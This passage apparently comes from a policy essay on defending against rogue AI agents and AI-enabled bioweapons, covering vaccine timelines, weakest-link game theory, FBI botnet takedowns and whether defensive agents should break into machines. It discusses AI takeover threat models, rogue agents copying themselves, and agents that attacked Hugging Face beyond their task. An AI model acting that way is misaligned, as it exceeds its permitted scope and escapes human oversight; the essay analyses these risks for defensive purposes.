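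The large trial is hard to shorten with intelligence alone. Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some to catch the disease. The first result came after 95 had fallen ill, 90 of whom had received the placebo. Better AI can choose trial sites where infections are rising, spot safety problems sooner and write the application to the regulator, but researchers still have to wait for volunteers to be exposed to the virus. AI may do more to shorten manufacture, by planning factories and finding substitutes for scarce ingredients, though these improvements take effect only once somebody builds the factories.

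Delivery follows a different rule from design. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, although several good vaccines had existed for a year. A better design wouldn't have reached them any sooner unless it was also easier to make, store or give. AI designers could probably contribute most to delivery through these improvements, since a vaccine that needs no freezer and only one dose reduces everyone else's work.

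The two days are also a misleading measure of how hard design is. Researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which part of the virus to target. They had also spent more than thirty years looking for an HIV vaccine by 2020 and had not found one. An engineered pathogen might be more like HIV than Covid-19. In that case, design would be the bottleneck, and a capability lead could decide whether there was a vaccine at all.

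In 2013, before modern AI, the genomics institute JCVI and its partners showed that they could build synthetic viruses for use in influenza vaccines in just over four days. After that, it still takes months of work before a vaccine can protect anyone.

Britain is investing in the early stages. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic for a laboratory that will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The companies are contributing computing power, model credits, access to their models and technical support. These resources suit a best-shot task, but they don't provide factories to make vaccines or nurses to give injections.

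Defenders can get more out of a lead by using it before an outbreak. If they design and test vaccines in advance for the main families of viruses, part of the early trial work will already be done when a new member of a family appears. Earlier detection also helps, because every later stage can start sooner. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threat it poses. This kind of preparation best supports that view, because it saves time even if defenders have lost their lead by the time of the emergency.

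### Slowing the spread

People need protection during the months without a vaccine. Masks, filters and ventilation work even if nobody has identified the pathogen, provided it spreads through the air. Each protected person and each building with clean air reduces infections a little.

Small reductions in transmission compound during the wait for a vaccine. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, and each case infects an average of 1.2 other people about six days later. After 342 days, the time from the publication of the Covid-19 genome to the authorisation of Moderna's vaccine, each round of infection produces about 3.3 million new cases. If cleaner air and better masks cut transmission by a twelfth, from 1.2 to 1.1, each round produces only about 23,000, less than a hundredth as many. If defenders can get the average below 1, the outbreak shrinks before the vaccine arrives.

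The measures also reinforce one another. If each case would normally infect three people, masks that prevent 30% of transmission reduce that number to 2.1. Clean air that prevents 30% of the remainder reduces it to about 1.5, and a vaccination campaign that prevents 40% of what is left reduces it to about 0.9. An outbreak shrinks once the number is below one, which none of the three measures would have achieved alone. Nobody has to carry out their part perfectly, so lapses matter much less than they do in DNA screening.

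A capability lead helps only indirectly. AI might design a cheaper filter or a more comfortable mask, but people still have to make, buy and use them. Stocks matter too, because factories can't equip everyone in the first week of an outbreak. During that time, a country where every household already has a mediocre mask may be safer than one that has only a design for an excellent mask.

As with containing or removing a copying agent, vaccination is a total-effort task if the aim is to reduce disease and closer to a weakest-link task if the aim is to eradicate the pathogen. Smallpox vaccination saved millions of lives long before the last natural case in 1977. Defenders could likewise prevent most deaths from an engineered pathogen without eradicating it.

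### Can one lost domain undo the whole defence?

Some writers on AI safety draw a much darker conclusion from the weakness of biological defences. They imagine defensive AI systems protecting several domains, such as computer networks, public information and biology, with overlapping layers in each. They argue that the whole defence fails if a hostile AI can win in any one domain where winning is enough for it to take over. They call this a theorem and suggest that an extremely deadly bioweapon might meet the condition. Their rough assessment, which they call speculative, is that biology currently favours the attacker more than any other domain they consider.

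The argument is valid, and it applies the weakest-link rule to domains instead of networks. Suppose defenders hold each of four domains with probability 99% and biology with probability 60%. They hold all five 58% of the time. Making the other four perfectly safe would raise that only to 60%. Better cyber defence can't make up for a successful biological attack, and it might fail during one because the people who run the networks would be ill or at home.

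It is much less clear whether the condition holds. A pandemic that killed many millions would be a catastrophe, but it would not give the agent control of anything. An agent that wanted to take over, rather than just destroy, would still depend on infrastructure that people maintain, as Christiano noted, unless machines could do that work. It might gain more from a credible threat than from an attack, but a threat would give defenders some time to respond.

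Another problem with the argument is that it treats biology as a single contest, when a biological attack is a chain of steps, like the takeover of a network. The agent has to obtain materials, find a laboratory and equipment, have somebody do the work, and produce something that works outside the laboratory. Other barriers can therefore still stop an attack that gets past DNA screening. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, considers border checks as one such barrier. American border agents can already seize suspicious biological material, although they lack standard procedures for identifying it.

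An agent might also avoid DNA screening altogether, since synthetic DNA isn't the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen, as Gronvall points out. She considers screening one tool among many and would also put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that help whatever the origin of a pandemic. Her advice suits the problem, because a vaccine or a filter still helps after every attempt to stop the attack has failed.

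Pessimists also argue that defensive AI must obey the law while hostile AI need not. For example, a company has to show in trials that its vaccine is safe, but an attacker has no such requirement. However, an attacker that doesn't test its pathogen may well release something harmless, and testing takes more laboratory work, which gives defenders more chances to notice.

### The need for hands

The July agents could try thousands of commands against Hugging Face because a failed command set them back very little. Laboratory experiments, by contrast, take days, use up materials and can fail for reasons that are hard to diagnose from a written description. This is the best reason to doubt that a rogue agent could produce a pathogen without human help, and it applies even to an agent that knows more biology than any person.

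An agent could try to recruit people, but instructions only partly make up for a lack of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Some had help from AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the models dated from the middle of 2025. The trial is evidence that a lack of practical skill was a real barrier then, but it is weaker evidence that this will stop a current model from guiding someone through the work.

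An agent with a trained accomplice would be in a stronger position but easier to investigate, since the accomplice has a name, an employer and a bank account. Customer checks are most useful when a person has to answer for each order. Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for accomplices by carrying out experiments for remote customers. Protection would then depend on the least careful laboratory, just as it depends on the least careful DNA supplier.

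## Who pays for defence, and when one defender can act for all

The aggregation rule strongly influences who will pay for a defence. Varian analysed this for two players who each choose how much effort to put into a shared system. A player with a great deal to lose will often supply a total-effort or best-shot defence alone, but a weakest-link defence gets only as much effort as the less motivated player will make.

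### A laboratory and a small host

In Varian's model, player i gains vᵢ if the system works, and each unit of effort costs that player cᵢ. The expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here F is the aggregation rule (the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts), and P gives the probability that the system works at the resulting level of protection. Each extra unit of protection raises P by less than the last.

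Suppose P(F) = F / (1 + F), so that one unit of protection gives a 50% chance of success and four units give 80%. A working system is worth 144 to an AI laboratory and 25 to a small hosting firm, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. A player who has to provide all the protection stops at √(v/c) − 1 units, because any further effort would cost more than it brings in. The laboratory therefore stops at 11 units and the host at 4.

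| Rule | What the players choose | Chance of success | Best for the pair | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Laboratory 11, host 0 | 92% | 12 in total | 92% |
| Best-shot | Laboratory 11, host 0 | 92% | 12 from one player | 92% |
| Weakest-link | Equal efforts, from 0 to 4 each | 0–80% | 8.2 each | 89% |

Under total effort, the laboratory will bring the sum up to 11 whatever the host does, so the host does nothing. Under both total effort and best-shot, the player with the higher ratio of benefit to cost provides all the defence. Because the two players have 169 at stake between them, 12 units would be better for the pair, but would raise their combined net benefit by only 0.1.

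Under weakest-link defence, neither player gains by doing more than the other, so they can settle at any equal level up to 4. The host won't go higher, even though the laboratory would match it up to 11. The best outcome for the pair has a net benefit of 134. They get 7 less than that if they settle at 4, and nothing if they settle at zero.

A capability lead makes effort cheaper for whoever has it. If the laboratory's costs fall to a quarter, it supplies 23 units under total effort or best-shot, and the chance of failure falls from 8.3% to 4.2%. Under weakest-link nothing changes, because the host still won't supply more than 4 units. If the host's costs fall to a quarter instead, it is willing to supply up to 9 units, and the chance of failure under weakest-link can fall from 20% to 10%.

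The example makes the laboratory's choice look better than it is because it leaves out everyone else's losses. If the public had 10,000 at stake, the best amount of protection under total effort or best-shot would be 99 units, with a 1% chance of failure, but the laboratory would still stop at 11. A frontier laboratory has its own reasons to detect rogue agents, since it can lose its models, customers and reputation, but it will probably spend less on detection than the public would want.

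Two laboratories may also wait for each other to pay. If both have 144 at stake and one pays for 11 units of best-shot protection, the one that pays nets 121 and the other nets 132, so each would rather the other paid. In theory, a laboratory could gain by announcing first that it won't pay, leaving the other to pay. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested this kind of first-mover advantage in a two-person experiment based on another of Varian's models, in which contributions add up. Taking turns did reduce total contributions, but moving first brought no advantage, because people sometimes punished an early low contributor by giving less.

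### What people contribute

Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest-link, where a player who shirks lowers her own protection, and the most under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on pairs of players under all three rules. When the players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction. When they chose at the same time, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

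Larger groups behave differently. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) put students in teams of four for 20 rounds. Each student split some money between a private account and the team, and the team's output depended on the average contribution (a total-effort task), the lowest or the highest. In some sessions, the lowest contributor got no share of the output.

| Rule | Average contribution | Output, as a share of the maximum | Average contribution with exclusion | Output with exclusion |
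|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 31% | 31% | 88% | 88% |
| Weakest-link | 22% | 13% | 44% | 26% |
| Best-shot | 35% | 79% | 99% | 100% |

The best-shot teams did well without enforcement, although they wasted money when several members paid for something one could have supplied. The weakest-link teams contributed the least and got even less in return. The 31% contribution under total effort is somewhat low. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of such experiments, gives 40% to 60% of the group's best outcome as typical, where a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

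The threat of exclusion worked much better under the other two rules than under weakest-link, where the excluded student's low contribution still set the output for everyone else. Weakest-link output rose to 61% only when the remaining members also divided the excluded student's share. Exclusion may work better on a computer network, which can disconnect a careless member altogether.

The size of the group matters even more. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from weakest-link games in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. By the fifth round, both players were choosing the highest effort in 86% of pairs. All three players were doing so in 18% of groups of three, while 37% of those groups had fallen to the lowest level. So had 80% of groups of six and all 14 groups of eight or more.

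Players in these games gain nothing by letting the others down, but they may still fail because they doubt that the others will do their part. In Weber's version, a player who chooses 7 earns 90 cents if everyone else does too, but loses 30 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 1 earns 30 cents for certain, so choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. If each other player chooses 7 with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses 1, that chance is 90% in a pair but 31% in a group of twelve. Thousands of firms on connected networks look more like the group of twelve. When Varian assumes that players reach the best of the possible outcomes, he removes doubt about the others, and so finds that identical players do as well in a large weakest-link group as in a small one.

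Experimenters have found some ways to raise effort. Weber started with pairs and gradually added players, up to twelve. Several groups kept their effort above the minimum, provided the newcomers had seen the earlier results, whereas effort collapsed in every group that began with twelve. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, let one member of a group of four choose first, in public. This helped some groups, but most stayed at low effort. Small firms may therefore not follow the example of a laboratory that secures its own systems.

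A clear target seems more promising. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) put students in groups of ten, gave each student 20 tokens, and charged everyone in the group 15 euros if any member contributed less than a required amount. When the students knew that the requirement was 15 tokens, 30% of groups met it without pledges and 90% met it after exchanging non-binding pledges. When the requirement could be anything from 10 to 20 tokens, the average chance of success was 15%, even with pledges. Average contributions barely changed, and the groups failed because of a few people, including the 5% who gave nothing.

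On this evidence, a specific rule such as "no default passwords, and patches for serious flaws within two weeks" should work better than a duty to take reasonable care. But how much security is enough depends on the attacker's ability, which nobody knows in advance, so regulators may have to revise such rules each time a new open-weight model comes out.

### Standards, liability and subsidy

A fine can correct the shortfall under total effort. Varian would impose it on whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply and set it equal to everyone else's losses. Under weakest-link, where defence needs effort from every player, making one player compensate the others for every failure doesn't work. If the host had to cover all the laboratory's losses, the laboratory would have no reason to take care.

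Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a player is liable only for falling below it. In the example, the right standard is 8.2 units. A host that meets it nets 14.1, while one that stays at 4 units and pays for the laboratory's expected losses nets −12.8. The standard also gives both players a level to settle on.

This rule may not deter small firms that can't afford to pay full damages. A host that can pay only 10 before going bankrupt nets 14.2 by ignoring the standard, slightly more than by meeting it. A victim must also prove whose neglect let the attacker in, which is difficult if the agent passed through several companies' machines. Inspecting hosts before an attack avoids both problems but costs money even if no attack comes.

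A subsidy can leave both the laboratory and the host better off. If the laboratory pays about 70% of the host's security costs, the host will voluntarily choose 8 units. The host's net benefit rises from 16 to about 20, and the laboratory's rises from 111 to 114 after paying the subsidy. But subsidising two such hosts would cost the laboratory about 11.5, more than the 8.9 it would gain from better protection.

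In the earlier example of a thousand networks, 50 of them weak, a private payer gets little for securing just one. Making the first weak network perfectly safe raises the chance of no breach anywhere by 0.16 percentage points. Securing the last one, after the other 49, raises it by 1.9 points, about twelve times as much. Few firms would pay to secure the first network, but a government that pays for all 50 gets the whole benefit.

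The subsidy also has to fund protection rather than backups. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extends Varian's model to many players and lets each divide its spending between protection, which everyone shares, and self-insurance, such as backups. A firm that expects its neighbours to be careless has good reason to prefer backups, which restore its files after an attack but don't stop a rogue agent from running on its server.

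### Cleaning computers without waiting for their owners

Governments sometimes do the defensive work themselves. In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install *web shells*, small programs that let them come back and control a server. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained. That April, with a warrant from a federal court in Texas, the FBI sent a command through each of one hacking group's remaining shells to make the server delete the shell. The FBI did not ask the owners first, but tried to notify them afterwards.

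It has since used similar methods against *botnets*, networks of hijacked machines under an attacker's control, and other malware.

| Target | Announced | Machines cleaned | What the operation left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells | April 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | The flaws in Exchange, and any other malware |
| KV botnet | January 2024 | Hundreds of US home and office routers | Old routers, many without further security updates |
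| PlugX | January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers | Infected USB drives, and computers abroad |
| Gootloader | November 2026 | Over 100 servers | Infected computers whose owners still had to act |

Chinese state hackers used the KV botnet to hide their traffic while breaking into American infrastructure, and another Chinese group used PlugX to steal information. Criminals used Gootloader to break into computers and sell the access to extortionists. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018, far more than the number of servers the authorities cleaned. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is working with internet providers to find and notify the victims.

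These operations change the structure of the task. Suppose one capable defender can raise any neglected machine to a security level y. Protection then becomes

X = max(y, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ))

which puts a best-shot term around the weakest-link rule. With contributions of 2, 5 and 9 and a y of 6, protection rises from 2 to 6 without any further effort from the owners. But the formula holds only if the defender can reach every machine below y. If it can't reach the owner who contributed 2, protection stays at 2.

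The FBI could act for so many owners because every machine had the same malware, PlugX, which offered the same way in and had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia, a French security company, had taken over an address from which the malware accepted orders, and it worked with the French police and the FBI on the removal. US court rules also changed in 2016 to let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal districts, so investigators don't need a warrant from each.

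But an American warrant doesn't authorise the FBI to clean a computer in Brazil. Sekoia had seen PlugX infections in about 170 countries and let each government decide whether to have the infected machines in its country cleaned.

Cleaning a machine also doesn't prevent reinfection. The FBI left the Exchange flaws unpatched. On the routers, it blocked the hackers' communications, but restarting a router removed the block and left the router open to reinfection. In November 2024, the security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the KV hackers were rebuilding their botnet on similar old routers. If attackers retake a tenth of the remaining clean machines every month, 72% of the cleaned machines are infected again after a year.

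The FBI limited the risk of damage by testing its commands beforehand and removing only specific files. By its own account, it did not collect the owners' data or disrupt the machines' normal work. Repairing the underlying flaw would protect the owner for longer, but it would also mean changing software that a business depends on.

Cutting off the attacker can be easier than cleaning every machine. Sality, a botnet that infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, had no central server to seize because its machines passed messages to one another. According to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike tampered with the lists that infected machines kept of each other, which permanently cut off the botnet's operator. Owners still have to remove the malware, but nobody can use it to send their machines new commands.

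That would do much less against a rogue AI agent, because each copy can decide for itself what to do. The agent may also leave defenders no usable way into the machine. It can close the flaw it came through, and it won't have a command for deleting itself unless a developer built one in and the agent failed to remove it. Defenders would probably have to break into such a machine to clean it.

### Should defensive agents break in to make repairs?

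GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardened range was 168 dollars a run. At that price, entering 4,258 networks would cost about 715,000 dollars. A model that can take over a network could then fix the vulnerability it used. A capability lead would then help protect machines whose owners never install anything, which is where it otherwise helps least.

It would also be much faster than the current procedure. The PlugX removal needed nine warrants and ran from August 2024 to January 2025, whereas Palisade's test agents needed an hour at most to make a copy. If defenders had to wait months for permission, the copies would have moved to other machines before they could act.

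In August 2003, an unknown programmer tried a crude version of this by releasing Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks, and administrators had to fight it like any other worm. An AI agent could be more careful, but it would face a wider variety of machines. If one repair in 10,000 breaks something important, cleaning the PlugX computers would probably break nothing important, while repairing 11 million devices would cause about 1,100 failures, some of them perhaps in hospitals. A single mistake in the agent's method could also break thousands of similar machines at once. Trying each repair on a few machines first would catch many such mistakes, but it would slow the work somewhat.

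A defensive agent also has to tell rogue agents from legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of a million machines host a rogue copy, and the defender recognises 99% of the copies but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean machines. It would delete 99 rogue copies and about 1,000 legitimate programs, so more than nine in ten deletions would be mistakes. The FBI hardly had this problem, because it was looking for known files.

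Owners may do less to defend themselves if they expect a government to do it for them. In the formula above, a host that would have made 4 units of effort has no reason to make any once it expects a government to provide 6. If the government's agent then fails or arrives late, the host has no protection. A government could reduce this effect by charging owners for the clean-up and giving them a deadline to replace equipment that nobody can patch.

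The most serious objection concerns control. A fleet of agents able and permitted to enter almost any network is close to what people fear from a rogue agent. The July agents attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that this was outside their task. If a defensive agent strayed in the same way, outsiders might not notice, since breaking in would be its normal work. Anyone who stole the fleet's credentials would gain the same access. Foreign governments would also have trouble telling a repair from an attack, and a country that found American agents in its hospitals' networks might well retaliate.

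Defenders can get much of the benefit without breaking into machines if owners agree in advance. Automatic updates already work this way, because the customer accepts that the maker may change the software later. Hosting contracts could let the provider isolate or repair a compromised server, and an internet provider can cut off an infected router without entering it. A small clinic can hand its security to a specialist firm, which reduces the number of separate defenders who must all do well, but one error at the firm then exposes every client.

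A court could approve a short list of repairs for machines outside any such agreement before an emergency, and require a person to authorise each operation. A defensive agent under these limits would be slower and less flexible than the rogue agent it was pursuing. It would have no authority in countries that had not agreed to let it in.
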